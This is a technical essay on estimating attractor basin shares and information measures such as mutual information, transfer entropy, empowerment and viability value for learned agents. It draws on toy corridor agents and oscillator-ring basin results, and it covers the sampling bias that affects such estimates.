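# Estimating attractor basins and information quantities in high-dimensional learned systems

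## What basin and information measures need from an agent

Goal-directedness is a system's tendency to bring about a particular outcome under varying circumstances. Researchers in physics, biology and artificial intelligence have proposed ways to measure it from a system's behaviour, without knowing what its designers intended. Many of these proposals draw on either dynamical systems theory or information theory. Dynamical systems theory, which describes how things change over time, provides measures of how reliably a system returns to its previous course after a disturbance. Information theory provides measures of how strongly an agent's internal state and actions are related to the state of its surroundings.

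The definitions are exact, and for a very small system anyone can work out the values by hand. Neural networks and language-model agents have too many possible states to list, and nobody knows the probabilities that the formulas require. A language-model agent is a program in which a language model chooses actions, such as a web search or a command, and then reads the result. To learn what would have happened if one thing had been different, an experimenter usually has to change that thing and run the system again. Researchers therefore work with estimates, which can differ greatly from the quantities in the definitions.

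### Attractors, basins and disturbances

An attractor is a state, or set of states, that a system settles into and returns to after small disturbances. For example, a ball in a bowl settles at the bottom. Its basin of attraction is the set of all starting states from which the system ends up in that attractor, and the boundary between two basins is called a separatrix.

Alex Flint's essay *The ground of optimization* defines an optimizing system as one that tends to evolve towards a small set of target configurations from anywhere in a larger set, the basin of attraction, and continues to do so when perturbed along the way. Flint's simplest example is a short program that finds the square root of two by repeatedly taking small steps downhill on an error function. If someone overwrites the current estimate while the program is running, the next steps correct it, and the program still prints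 the same answer, given time to converge. Most software would crash or print nonsense if its data were overwritten in this way. The definition applies to the whole closed system and does not require separating the optimizer from what it optimizes, so a tree qualifies, and a ball rolling into a valley qualifies weakly.

Flint describes robustness in terms of the number of dimensions along which one can disturb a system without changing where it ends up, and the size of the disturbance it can absorb along each. A self-driving car may cope well with being moved to a different stretch of road but badly with a change to the memory registers that hold its code. Similarly, a robot moving a vase can handle a good deal of interference with the vase, but many small changes to the robot itself would leave it inert.

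This is still a qualitative definition. To give a basin a size, somebody has to decide how much weight each state in it gets. Physicists who study power grids and other systems with several attractors do this with a probability distribution. In the version that Schultz, Menck and colleagues (2016), in *Potentials and Limits to Basin Stability Estimation*, set out, a random disturbance knocks the system off its attractor $A$ into a state $x$ drawn from a distribution $\mu$, which encodes what is known about which disturbances are likely. The quantity of interest is the probability that the system comes back:

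$$S(A)=\int \mathbf{1}[x\in B(A)]\,d\mu(x)$$

Here $B(A)$ is the basin, and the indicator $\mathbf{1}$ equals 1 for states inside it and 0 for states outside. Researchers call the resulting number basin stability. A plainer name is basin share, since it is the share of disturbances, weighted by likelihood, that the system recovers from.

Estimating it takes four steps: draw $N$ starting states from $\mu$, run the system from each until it is clear where it settles, count the $M$ runs that reach $A$, and report $M/N$. The standard error is $\sqrt{S(1-S)/N}$ however many dimensions the system has, which with 100 runs and a true share of one half comes to 0.05. (What such a number reveals about the shape of a large basin is a separate and harder matter.)

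For example, a toy agent starts in the middle of a corridor of five cells, numbered 1 to 5. Food is in cell 1 or cell 5 with equal probability, and the agent has one bit of memory that correctly records which. At each step, the agent moves one cell towards the end indicated by the bit, and it stays there once it arrives. The target set contains the configurations in which the agent and the food are in the same cell.

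If a disturbance moves the agent to a random cell, the agent reaches the food from any of the five in at most four steps, so its basin share is 1. If the disturbance also resets the bit with a fair coin flip, the agent walks to the empty end half the time and stays there, so its basin share is 1/2. The agent and the target are the same in both cases. Only $\mu$, the distribution of disturbances, has changed, so a basin share means very little when quoted without it.

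### Information shared and information transferred

Information theory starts from entropy, $H(X)$, the average uncertainty about a variable $X$. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit. Mutual information is the amount by which knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another:

$$I(X;Y)=\mathbb{E}\big[\log r(X,Y)\big],\qquad r(x,y)=\frac{p(x,y)}{p(x)\,p(y)}$$

Here $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over all pairs of values, with likelier pairs counting for more. Base-2 logarithms give the answer in bits and natural logarithms give it in nats; 1 nat is about 1.44 bits. The fraction compares how often two values occur together with how often they would if they were independent. In the corridor, "food left, bit left" has probability 1/2, but would have probability 1/4 if food and bit were independent, so the fraction is 2. The same is true for "food right, bit right". The base-2 logarithm of 2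 is 1, so the food and the bit share 1 bit of information.

Mutual information does not measure whether what an agent knows is useful to it. Kolchinsky and Wolpert (2018), in *Semantic information, autonomous agency, and nonequilibrium statistical physics*, describe a creature that has 1,001 bits of mutual information with its environment. One bit specifies which of two places holds its food, and the other 1,000 make no difference to its survival.

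Often the interesting question is how much one variable adds to what a third already reveals. Conditional mutual information, in the notation of Wibral, Lizier and Priesemann (2014), in *Bits from Biology for Computational Intelligence*, is

$$I(X;Y\mid Z)=H(X\mid Z)-H(X\mid Y,Z)$$

The conditional mutual information $I(X;Y\mid Z)$ is the uncertainty about $X$ given $Z$, minus the uncertainty about $X$ given both $Y$ and $Z$. If an onlooker sees the agent still in cell 3, the held bit provides 1 bit of information about the food. Once the agent has moved to cell 2 or cell 4, its position already provides that information, so the held bit adds none.

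Transfer entropy applies the same idea to processes that unfold in time. Plain mutual information is symmetric, so it has no direction, and it can be high between two processes that never exchange anything and merely respond to a common input. Schreiber, in *Measuring Information Transfer* (2000), got round this by conditioning on the receiving process's own past. The transfer entropy from $Y$ to $X$ is how much the past of $Y$ helps to predict the next step of $X$ for someone who already knows the past of $X$:

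$$T_{Y\to X}=I\big(X_{t+1};\,Y_t^{(l)}\mid X_t^{(k)}\big)$$

The superscripts give the number of past steps used in the calculation. Let $Y$ be the food's location and $X$ the agent's position, with one past step of each. The agent always starts in cell 3, so its position doesn't help predict its first move, but the food's location predicts it perfectly. Transfer entropy is therefore 1 bit at the first step. From the second step on it is 0, because an agent in cell 2 is on its way to cell 1, so the food's location adds no information.

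Both values can be misleading. The agent learned nothing at the first step, since it already held the answer. The bit of transfer entropy appears only because the calculation left the agent's memory out of its state. If the state includes the held bit, as in Kolchinsky and Wolpert's food-seeking model, transfer entropy is 0 from the start. Wibral and colleagues warn more generally that an incomplete description of a process's state can produce apparent transfer where there is none, or even reverse its direction. The 0 at later steps can also mislead, because an agent in cell 2 still depends on its bit. If someone flips the bit, the agent will turn round and walk to the wrong end.

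The meaning of a correctly computed transfer entropy is also disputed. *Information Flows?* (2015) argues that it does not measure information flow, because it assigns to a single source influences that have no single location. Suppose an agent steps left when its own coin matches a coin in the environment, and right when they differ. Neither coin alone predicts the move. Once the agent's coin is known, however, the environment's coin predicts the move completely, so the transfer entropy from the environment is a full bit, even though that information comes from the two coins together. It seems safest to interpret transfer entropy as a measure of prediction.

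### What the agent could do, and what it needs to know

Empowerment turns from what the agent knows to what it can bring about. Jung, Polani and Stone (2012), in *Empowerment for Continuous Agent-Environment Systems*, define the empowerment of a state $s$ as the largest mutual information the agent could create between its actions $A$ and the later state $S'$, where $A$ may be a sequence of several actions:

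$$C(s)=\max_{p(a)} I(A;S'\mid s)$$

Empowerment is roughly the logarithm of the number of distinct outcomes the agent can reliably reach. It is zero when every action leads to the same result. The corridor agent can move left or right, and a wall stops any move beyond the end. From the middle, one action can take it to either of two cells, so its empowerment is 1 bit. Four actions make 16 possible sequences, which together reach all five cells, so its empowerment is $\log_2 5$, or about 2.32 bits. The food and the held bit do not affect these values. *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that empowerment depends on the state, the dynamics of the environment and the available actions, but not on the policy, the rule by which the agent picks its actions.

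That makes it awkward for anyone who wants to compare two agents in the same environment, and the maximization is hard to compute besides. Effective empowerment replaces the best possible distribution of actions with the one the agent actually follows. Song, Gore and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents*, write it as

$$\mathcal{E}(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{s_t}\big[I(a_t;s_*\mid s_t)\big]$$

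where $\pi$ is the policy, $s_*$ is the state a random number of steps later (nearer steps are likelier), and the average runs over the states the agent encounters. For a language-model agent the policy depends on the model and also on the prompt, any stored memories and whatever reasoning the model writes out before acting. Change the prompt and effective empowerment can change, even though the classical quantity stays where it was.

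In the corridor, effective empowerment depends on what counts as the state. If only position counts, the agent in the middle cell goes left half the time and right half the time, its later position reveals which, and effective empowerment there is 1 bit. If the state also includes the held bit, the state fixes the action, and effective empowerment is 0. This is because the mutual information between action and later state cannot exceed the entropy of the action given the current state, an inequality that *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (2025) uses to get an upper bound. An agent that always knows exactly what to do can therefore score zero, the same as one whose actions have no effect. Song and colleagues, who propose the measure as a stand-in for general capability, collect their data from agents prompted with varied goals, which makes the agents' actions vary in ways that a single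 fixed goal would not. Experiments are needed to determine whether the measure does track capability.

None of the measures so far tests whether the agent would suffer from losing the information it has. Viability value does. Kolchinsky and Wolpert split the world into a system and its environment and choose a viability function $V$, which scores how well the system is keeping itself in existence at some later time $\tau$. Then they compare two futures:

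$$\Delta V=V(p_{X_\tau})-V(\hat p_{X_\tau})$$

In the first case, with distribution $p$, the system runs normally. In the second, with distribution $\hat p$, an initial scramble removes every correlation between the system and its environment but leaves each otherwise unchanged. For example, suppose there are many corridors, and the agents are shuffled among them. Each agent still holds a bit that indicates left or right equally often, but the bit now refers to a different corridor. Every agent normally finds its food, but only half do after the shuffle. If viability is the probability that the agent gets its food, it falls from 1 to 1/2, so the viability value of the information is 1/2.

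The viability value can be negative. An agent that always walks away from the end its bit indicates would do better with a scrambled bit, and its value is −1/2.

The viability value depends on the choice of viability function. Kolchinsky and Wolpert use negative entropy by default, because a living thing has to keep itself in a narrow range of states, but they also mention the probability of being in a viable state as an alternative. Applied to the corridor agent's position, negative entropy gives a viability value of zero, because the agent finishes at one end or the other with equal probability whether its bit is right or wrong. Their own model avoids this by assigning 100 bits of internal entropy to being dead, because there are many more ways to be dead than alive. The viability value also depends on the choice of time $\tau$. It is 0 after one step, when no agent that began in the middle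 has reached either end, and 1/2 after two steps. The boundary between system and environment also has to be chosen.

A system can have a large basin share and almost no viability value. A ball returns to the bottom of its valley from anywhere on the slopes, whichever valley it is in. Rocks last about as long in one field as in another, so Kolchinsky and Wolpert give them a viability value near zero. A bird that has hidden its winter food, by contrast, may starve if it is moved to an unfamiliar forest. A large basin is evidence that a system ends up in the same place, but not that it uses information to get there.

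### What counts as the state of a learned system

Everything above was easy because the corridor has only 20 configurations, few enough to check by hand. The agent can be in five positions, its bit has two values, and the food can be in two places.

For a neural network, it isn't obvious what to put in the list. Candidates include the activations, which are the internal numbers the network computes while processing an input, and the context, which is the text a language model takes as input, including its own earlier output. For an agent, the list could also include the environment, such as files, web pages and the contents of a database. Another candidate is the weights, which are the numbers that training adjusts and that normally stay fixed afterwards.

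Wibral and colleagues define the state of a process as the smallest collection of present and past variables that makes everything earlier irrelevant to what comes next. For a language model producing text by itself, the context meets this definition, because the model computes its activations afresh from the context and the weights. For an agent with tools, the context is not enough, since the next web page depends on the web. The weights are part of the state when the process under study is training, and stay fixed when it is a conversation. An experimenter can still perturb the weights of a finished model, but the model might well tolerate large changes to its context and hardly any to its weights. Each choice of variables gives a different space with different basins, so a basin's share of one space does not carry over to another.

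Whichever choice one makes, there are too many states to list. Zekri, Odonnat and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models as Markov Chains*, show that a language model with a vocabulary of $T$ tokens (words or pieces of words) and a context window of $K$ tokens is equivalent to a Markov chain, a process whose next state depends only on its present one. The chain has on the order of $T^K$ states. For a vocabulary of 50,000 and a modest window of 1,000 tokens, that number has about 4,700 digits. Like the corridor, the language model has a table of transition probabilities from which everything else follows in principle, but the table is too large to write down.

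Most of those contexts are gibberish, but even the plausible ones are too numerous to list. *Memory as a Markov Matrix* (2026) estimates their number at about $T b^{K-1}$, where $b$ is the number of words that could sensibly come next, which is far smaller than the whole vocabulary. Even if $b$ is as low as 10, the number of plausible contexts for the same window has about 1,000 digits. Activations and weights are worse in one respect, because they are continuous quantities in thousands or billions of dimensions, so their possible values cannot be listed even in principle.

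### Sampling, estimating and paying for reruns

When the states can't be enumerated, the experimenter has to sample them, which requires choosing $\mu$. An engineer who studies a power grid has some idea of which faults occur and how often, but there is no comparable record of disturbances to a language model's context. Random tokens would almost always be gibberish. A paraphrase of the last message, a false search result and a hostile instruction hidden in a web page are all more realistic, and an agent might nearly always recover from the paraphrase but hardly ever from the hostile instruction. Random noise in the activations can put a network into states that no input would produce. The experimenter also needs a rule for deciding where a run has ended up. The corridor agent stops walking, but a conversation may drift for a long time and then change course, so a rule that treats it as settled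 too early will assign it to the wrong basin.

Estimating information is a separate difficulty because the formulas contain probabilities and the experimenter has only samples. The plug-in estimator counts how often each value occurs and uses the frequencies as if they were the true probabilities, which Wibral and colleagues say leads almost inevitably to serious bias. Each additional conditioning variable leaves less data for each combination of values, and Schreiber already noted the "immense numerical problems" of conditioning on many variables. Song and colleagues point out that text adds another problem, because a web page or a game can describe the same situation in many different sentences, and a method that counts strings will treat each sentence as a new state. They instead use a variational estimator, which trains a network (the critic) to distinguish true pairs of variables from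 shuffled ones and computes an estimate from its scores. This estimator can handle paraphrase, but it is trained to maximize lower bounds on the information. Classical empowerment requires estimating information and also searching over distributions of action sequences. The number of sequences is the number of actions raised to the power of the number of steps, so six actions give 216 sequences over three steps and more than 60 million over ten.

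The measures also differ in how much running time they need from the agent. A rollout is one run of an agent or model from a given state onward, and a counterfactual rollout starts after someone has deliberately changed something, to compare with what happens otherwise. Mutual information, transfer entropy and effective empowerment describe what the agent normally does, so an experimenter can try to estimate them from records of ordinary runs. Basin share and viability value need counterfactual rollouts, because ordinary runs seldom contain the required disturbance or scramble. Estimating a basin share with a standard error of 0.025 takes 400 rollouts when the true share is near one half, and halving the error takes four times as many. A viability value needs a scrambled set of runs alongside the normal one. With 400 runs in each set and ten minutes per run, one estimate for one task takes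 133 hours of agent time. The experimenter must also restore the environment before each run, which is simple for a simulated corridor but may be impossible if the agent has sent an email.

Language models usually add randomness because they draw each token from a probability distribution. An undisturbed agent may therefore succeed on one run and fail on the next from the same starting state. Each starting state then has some probability of leading to the attractor, rather than lying inside or outside a basin, and the basin share becomes the average of that probability over $\mu$. One run per starting state still estimates this average correctly, but the experimenter has to repeat runs from the same state to tell whether an agent succeeds half the time from every state, or always from half the states and never from the rest.

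Repeats also measure the stochastic floor, which is how often two undisturbed runs from the same start end differently through random sampling alone. If a corridor agent built on a language model finds the food in 90% of undisturbed runs, two such runs will end differently 18% of the time. An experimenter who disturbs one run in each pair and sees different outcomes in 18 of 100 pairs therefore has no sign that the disturbance had an effect.

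## Theory: what random sampling can reveal about a basin

The standard error of a sampled basin share does not depend on the number of dimensions. For a true share $p$ and $N$ independent runs, it is $\sqrt{p(1-p)/N}$. With a share of 0.5 and 1,000 runs, it is 0.016, whether the system is a pendulum with two variables or a network with a billion. Each run may well take longer in the larger system, but the same precision doesn't require more runs.

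*Stochastic basins of attraction and generalized committor functions* (Lindner and Hellmann, 2018) extends basin share to noisy systems, where a run may leave the attractor after reaching it. One of its definitions replaces "ends up in $A$" with the average fraction of time that a run spends in $A$ up to a chosen horizon. Estimating this fraction takes the same sampling effort as in the deterministic case, but the answer now depends on the horizon as well as on the distribution of disturbances.

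Small basins are where sampling gets into trouble. For a small share, the error relative to the share itself is about $1/\sqrt{pN}$, so what matters is $pN$, the expected number of hits. A relative error of 10% takes about 100 hits, and for a basin with a share of one in a million that means about 100 million runs. At ten minutes per run, this comes to 1,900 years of running time. A search that finds nothing gives only an upper limit. After 1,000 runs without a hit, one can be 95% confident that the share is below 0.3%, but it could be 0.1% or $10^{-30}$. (Physicists can measure much smaller volumes with methods that start from a known attractor and work outwards.)

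The formula also assumes that each run was assigned to the right attractor. Schultz and colleagues found that when the boundary between basins was fractal, rounding errors in a simulation sent individual runs to the wrong attractor but barely changed the estimated shares. But for riddled basins, in which every point has pieces of another basin arbitrarily close by, a change in numerical precision shifted the estimates by up to 50%.

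### A ring with known basins

A basin share does not show where the basin lies. A compact ball around the attractor and a tangle of thin strands all over the space could have the same share. For most high-dimensional systems, researchers can study basin shapes only through simulations. *The Tentacles Landscape* (Groisman, 2026) proves what the basins look like for a family of models simple enough to analyse completely.

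The model consists of $n$ oscillators in a ring. One can think of each as a clock hand at an angle $\theta_i$, which feels a pull from its two neighbours:

$$\dot\theta_i=f(\theta_{i+1}-\theta_i)+f(\theta_{i-1}-\theta_i)$$

The function $f$ gives the strength of the pull for each angle between two neighbours. Groisman assumes that $f$ is smooth, that the two neighbours pull on each other equally and in opposite directions, and that the pull keeps growing until the hands point in opposite directions, at an angle of $\pi$ radians. The attractors are the twisted states, in which each hand is ahead of the previous one by the same angle and these angles add up to $q$ full turns around the ring. When $q=0$, all the hands point the same way, which is the synchronized state. A ring of 100 oscillators has 99 such attractors, from $q=-49$ to $q=49$.

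The proofs about basins all rest on a conserved quantity. Take the angle $\eta_i$ from each hand to the next, counted between $-\pi$ and $\pi$, add up these angles around the ring and divide by $2\pi$. The result is always a whole number, because one full trip around the ring leads back to the hand where it began. This is the winding number. It could change only if the angle between some pair of neighbours passed through $\pi$, where the count jumps to $-\pi$. The angle changes at the rate

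$$\dot\eta_i=f(\eta_{i+1})-2f(\eta_i)+f(\eta_{i-1})$$

When $\eta_i = \pi$, $f(\eta_i)$ is at its maximum, so the terms for the pairs on either side cannot exceed it. The rate of change of $\eta_i$ is therefore zero or negative, and $\eta_i$ can't go past $\pi$. (The rate is zero only if the angles on both sides are also $\pi$, and by the same argument so are all the others. That state is an equilibrium that no run starting elsewhere reaches in finite time.) So the winding number stays the same for the whole run.

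Among all states with winding number $q$, the system's energy has a single lowest point, the $q$-twisted state, and every run goes downhill to it. The basin of the $q$-twisted state is therefore the set of all states with winding number $q$, apart from a set of zero volume. Adding up the angles is enough to find which basin a state belongs to, without running the system.

Working out the volumes is then a matter of probability. If the hands point in random directions, the angles between neighbours are independent and uniform, except for the last, which the others determine. The winding number is the sum of the independent ones divided by $2\pi$ and rounded to the nearest whole number. A sum of many independent terms follows a bell curve, in this case with variance $n/12$, so for large $n$ the basin share is

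$$S_q\approx\sqrt{\frac{6}{\pi n}}\;e^{-6q^2/n}$$

For $n=100$, the synchronized state ($q=0$) takes up about 14% of the space, the state with $q=5$ about 3%, and the state with $q=10$ about 0.03%. The eleven states from $q=-5$ to $q=5$ take up 94%, and the other 88 share the remaining 6%. Estimating a share to within 10% of its value takes about 620 random starts for $q=0$ and about 290,000 for $q=10$. These volumes do not depend on the function $f$, so they are the same for every pull that meets Groisman's assumptions.

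### Where the volume is

In a random state, each hand differs from its position in the synchronized state by a random angle between 0 and $\pi$, with a mean square of $\pi^2/3$. The straight-line distance between the two states over all $n$ hands is therefore close to $\sqrt{n\pi^2/3}$, or $1.81\sqrt n$, which is about 18 for $n=100$. Groisman proves that typical states inside the basin are just as far from the attractor as those outside it, for every $q$ that is small compared with $\sqrt n$. Knowing that a state will synchronize therefore reveals almost nothing about how close to synchrony it is now.

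Near the attractor the picture is different. To leave the basin, a kick has to drive the angle between some pair of neighbours to $\pi$. The shortest kick that does this to the synchronized state turns two neighbouring hands by a quarter turn each, in opposite directions, and leaves the others alone. Its length is $\sqrt{2(\pi/2)^2}=\pi/\sqrt2$, or about 2.22, however many oscillators there are. The system recovers from every kick shorter than that. For a state with $q$ twists, whose neighbours are already some way apart, the radius of this safe ball is

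$$R_q=\frac{\pi}{\sqrt2}\left(1-\frac{2|q|}{n}\right)$$

A kick in a random direction is spread over all the hands and travels further before it first leaves the basin. Groisman's formula for large $n$ gives an exit distance of about $(\pi/2)\sqrt{n/\log n}$, which is roughly 7 for $n=100$, still far short of 18. A ball of radius 2.22 contains less than one part in $10^{80}$ of the space, so almost all of the basin, which fills 14% of the space, lies outside that ball.

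Zhang and Strogatz (2021), in *Basins with Tentacles*, compared basins of this kind to an octopus, with a small head around the attractor and long tentacles that hold nearly all the volume. Groisman's theorem about these tentacles is that almost every straight line starting at a twisted state enters and leaves every basin infinitely many times, and that the fraction of the line's length inside each basin equals that basin's share of state space.

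This is not very remarkable, because angles repeat after a full turn and an infinite line therefore winds around the space forever. Groisman points out that the same would happen on a two-dimensional doughnut surface cut into two halves. The short line from an attractor to a random state, along which no hand moves more than half a turn, is more informative. From the synchronized state, this line crosses about $n/4$ basin boundaries, or 25 when $n=100$, whereas on the halved doughnut it would cross at most one. Each crossing raises or lowers the winding number by one, and most of these changes cancel, so the winding number at the end of the line is usually within a few units of zero.

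The boundaries also lie close to the random state at the far end. In a ring of 100 oscillators, about three of the angles in a random state are within 0.1 radians of $\pi$. The closest is on average 0.03 radians away, so a nudge of length 0.02 in the right direction would move the state into another basin. The synchronized state can withstand a nudge a hundred times as long. A very small nudge at the beginning can therefore divert a system that is sure to synchronize if left alone.

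Suppose two researchers test the synchronized state of this ring. One applies kicks in random directions, all shorter than 2.2, and every run comes back, so the estimated basin share is 1. The other sets all the hands at random, and about 14% of the runs come back. Both results are valid, but the researchers used different distributions of disturbances. A kick of length 2 spread evenly over the ring turns each hand by about 11 degrees, while resetting the hands at random turns each by 90 degrees on average. The relevant estimate depends on which disturbances the system will actually face.

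### The dispute over the synchronization basin

Physicists disagreed for years about the basins of this ring because they had measured them in these two ways. The dispute concerned the standard Kuramoto model, in which $f$ is the sine function. Wiley, Strogatz and Girvan (2006) started rings of 80 oscillators from random phases and found that basin shares followed a bell curve in $q$, $e^{-kq^2}$. An obvious reason to doubt this result was that covering the space with even ten points in each direction would take about $10^{80}$ starting states.

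In *The Size of the Sync Basin Revisited* (2017), Delabays, Tyloo and Jacquod instead derived the distance from each twisted state to the nearest saddle point on the edge of its basin. A saddle point is like a mountain pass between two valleys. With sine coupling, the distance to the nearest one is proportional to $1-4|q|/n$. Treating the basin as an $n$-dimensional cube with sides proportional to this distance gives a volume proportional to $(1-4|q|/n)^n$, which approaches $e^{-4|q|}$ for large $n$. This exponential law is inconsistent with the bell curve.

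Zhang and Strogatz made both kinds of measurement on a ring of 83 oscillators. They first sampled up to 10 million random starts. The estimates for $|q|$ below 7 had settled after 1 million starts and fitted the bell curve much better than the exponential. Estimating a proportion doesn't require the samples to cover the space. However, none of the starts led to a state with $|q|$ between 9 and 20.

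They then repeated the local measurement, picking 1,000 random directions from each twisted state and increasing the kick along each until the system no longer came back. The escape distances were all similar, which makes the basin look like a compact block. But the random starting points that had led to the same twisted state were much further from it, and the two sets of distances had essentially no overlap. Cubes built from the local measurements would together fill no more than about $10^{-34}$ of the space. The exponential law had left out the tentacles, which contain nearly all the volume.

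Researchers could copy another experiment in systems where proofs are unavailable. Zhang and Strogatz turned every oscillator by a random angle of up to a fraction $\alpha$ of half a turn, and gradually raised $\alpha$. The probability of return levelled off once $\alpha$ passed 0.8, whereas it should have kept falling towards zero if the basin were a compact block. Along individual directions, runs that had stopped returning began to return again at larger disturbances, which researchers would miss if they stopped at the first failure.

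Simulations alone could not determine which law is right, because the two differ most when $q$ is much above $\sqrt n$, and basins with such $q$ are too rare to sample. *The size of the sync basin resolved* (Groisman, De Vita and colleagues, 2025) gives an argument for the bell curve with sine coupling. Sine coupling weakens again when the angle between two neighbours exceeds a quarter turn, so the winding number can change early in a run. However, once an angle drops below a quarter turn, it stays below, and after a time proportional to $\log n$ all the angles have done so and the winding number is fixed.

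Influence spreads around the ring only from neighbour to neighbour, so distant oscillators are still practically independent at that time. In simulations with 1,280 oscillators, correlations were negligible between oscillators more than about six places apart. The winding number is then still a sum of nearly independent terms, so its distribution is a bell curve. Groisman's later paper describes this argument as partially rigorous, but it seems strong enough to settle the dispute over volumes.

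### What is proved and what is conjecture

The 2026 theorems do not cover the sine function, because they need a pull that grows all the way to half a turn. Without that, the sum of a state's initial angles does not determine its basin. For the Kuramoto ring, the law for volumes therefore rests on the 2025 argument and the simulations. Groisman says it is an open question whether the results about distances within a basin, the safe ball and the re-entering lines also hold for this ring. He expects similar behaviour for pulls that first grow and then weaken, and for oscillators on grids and random geometric networks.

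Groisman also thinks that the same picture may apply to glasses, packed spheres and the loss landscapes of neural networks, where simulations have suggested similar shapes. A loss landscape gives a network's error at every setting of its weights. However, the proof depends on a whole number that the dynamics conserve. Groisman lists landscapes without such a number as an open problem, and those of ordinary trained networks are probably among them.

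Zhang and Strogatz have a more general counting argument. If every basin fit inside a cube with sides 90% as long as those of the whole space, filling a 100-dimensional space would take at least $(1/0.9)^{100}$, or about 38,000, basins. A system with only 99 attractors can't have basins like that. In general, the basins can't all fit in such cubes if the number of attractors grows more slowly than exponentially with the dimension. This does not prove that the basins have tentacles, because a basin could also stretch unbroken across the space, as it does when there is only one attractor. Zhang and Strogatz predict that tentacles are the usual case because they are the least constrained way to fill the space.

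*Rare but stable* (Tchinda Djeudjo, O'Keeffe and Carletti, 2026) describes a case that looks different. It studies oscillators that also move around a ring, each interacting with all the others, and reports families of stable patterns that a million random starts never reached. Yet a pattern with $q=2$ survives random kicks of about 0.2 radians to every position and phase, and the largest kick a pattern can survive shrinks only roughly as $1/q$. Larger kicks gave no sign of tentacles, and the basins appeared to be compact.

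Most of these patterns are only neutrally stable, meaning nothing pulls the system all the way back after a small kick. "Surviving" here means that the pattern stays recognizable, so these are attractors only in a loose sense. Even so, they are a reason not to treat a state as fragile just because random starts never find it.

### Repeated disturbances

A basin share describes one disturbance, followed by as much time as the system needs to recover. A real system may be disturbed again before it recovers. In the ring, two kicks of length 1.2 are harmless separately, but if both push the same two neighbours apart in quick succession, their combined length is 2.4 and the system leaves the basin.

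In *Bounding the first exit from the basin*, Schultz, Hellmann and colleagues (2017) worked out how far apart in time disturbances must be for the basin share to remain a reliable guide. They define a finite-time basin share, $S(T)$, as the probability that the system returns to a small region around the attractor within a time $T$. They choose the region so that the distribution of states after a kick from anywhere inside it differs by at most $\epsilon$ from the distribution after a kick from the attractor itself. As $T$ grows, $S(T)$ rises towards the ordinary basin share $S$. The independence time is the shortest $T$ at which $S(T)$ is within a tolerance $\delta$ of $S$.

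If successive kicks are at least one independence time apart, and the system starts near the attractor, the probability that it stays in the basin through $k$ kicks satisfies

$$P_{\text{remain}}\ge(S-\delta-\epsilon)^k$$

Each time the system returns to the small region before the next kick, the outcome of that kick is effectively independent of the previous one, so the probabilities multiply.

The example is a damped, driven pendulum with a basin share of 0.9874, estimated from 20,000 starts. The independence time is about 60 time units for $\epsilon=0.1$ and about 100 for $\epsilon=0.01$, and $\delta$ is small enough to ignore. The pendulum stays in its basin through ten kicks at least 100 time units apart with a probability of at least 0.80. If the kicks are only 60 units apart, the guaranteed probability drops to 0.30. Multiplying the basin share by itself ten times would give 0.88 in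 both cases.

The bound held at all 100 spacings they simulated, but it is conservative because it ignores runs that are still returning when the next kick arrives and stay in the basin anyway. In another demonstration, the pendulum always recovered from a single kick, so its basin share was 1, but kicks of the same size every 0.1 time units soon drove it out of the basin.

Finite-time basin share is no harder to sample than ordinary basin share and has the same standard error. The experimenter only has to record when each run returns as well as whether it does. The theorem covers deterministic systems that settle at a single fixed point, so for a language-model agent it is at most a guide. An agent that needs ten steps to recover from a false search result and meets a new one every five steps could do much worse than you would expect from its basin share.

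## Theory: how far information can be estimated from samples

Mutual information is harder to estimate than a basin share. The number of samples needed grows with the number of states, and a count-based estimate from too few samples is usually too high.

### Why counting overestimates

If someone tosses two fair coins together four times, the first might come up heads, heads, tails, tails, and the second heads, tails, tails, tails. The coins are independent, so their mutual information is 0, but the plug-in estimator gives 0.31 bits for these four tosses. Mutual information can't be negative, so any chance association in the sample, positive or negative, raises the estimate above zero.

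*Bias-Corrected Estimators for Joint Entropy, Conditional Entropy, and Mutual Information* (2026) derives the average size of this error from the errors in the entropies. A finite sample tends to look less varied than its source, so counting underestimates entropy. For a variable with $K$ states and $N$ samples, the shortfall is about $(K-1)/2N$ nats. Mutual information equals $H(X)+H(Y)-H(X,Y)$, and the last term has the largest shortfall because there are $K_xK_y$ possible pairs. Subtracting a value that is too low makes the result too high:

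$$\text{bias}\approx\frac{(K_xK_y-1)-(K_x-1)-(K_y-1)}{2N}=\frac{(K_x-1)(K_y-1)}{2N}\ \text{nats}$$

Dividing by $\ln 2$ converts this to bits. For example, an experimenter might record 1,000 steps and sort an agent's observations into 16 categories and its actions into another 16. If the actions are independent of the observations, the estimate will still average $225/(2000\ln 2)$, or about 0.16 bits. Two such variables can share at most 4 bits, so the error is small compared with the information shared in a strong relationship, but it could easily be larger than the information shared in a weak one.

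One can subtract the expected bias, a method called the Miller–Madow correction. *Estimating Information-Theoretic Quantities* (2015) notes that the formula holds only when every possible outcome occurs many times. The experimenter also has to know how many outcomes are possible, and counting only the observed outcomes underestimates that number. These problems matter little when samples are very plentiful. *Internal Planning in Language Models* (2025) reports plug-in values for most of its experiments because far more samples could be generated than there were states.

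### Conditioning on the past

Transfer entropy needs more data, because it also conditions on the receiving process's own past. Barnett and Bossomaier (2012), in *Transfer Entropy as a Log-likelihood Ratio*, show that estimating it amounts to comparing two predictive models. One predicts the next step of $X$ from the past of $X$, and the other from the pasts of both $X$ and $Y$. The second model has more free parameters, so it fits the sample better even if $Y$ is irrelevant. In that case, for a large sample of size $N$, $2N$ times the estimate in nats approximately follows a chi-squared distribution whose mean is the number of extra parameters.

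The bias in a transfer entropy estimate can be calculated from the parameter counts in *Statistical inference of lead-lag at various timescales between asynchronous time series* (2022). With 16 states for each process and one past step of each, the larger model, which includes both processes' pasts, has $16\times15\times15=3{,}600$ extra parameters. For 1,000 samples, the expected estimate for unrelated processes is therefore $3600/(2000\ln 2)$, or about 2.6 bits out of a possible 4.

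This number indicates that bias is a problem, but it is not a usable estimate of the bias, because most of the $16^3=4{,}096$ combinations of the two past states and the next one never occur in 1,000 samples. *Information-theoretic analyses of neural data to minimize the effect of researchers' assumptions* (2022) restricts this kind of correction to cases with at least as many samples as states. If the two processes are independent and every state is equally likely, the plug-in estimate averages about 1.9 bits by direct calculation. Subtracting 2.6 bits would give an impossible value of −0.7 bits.

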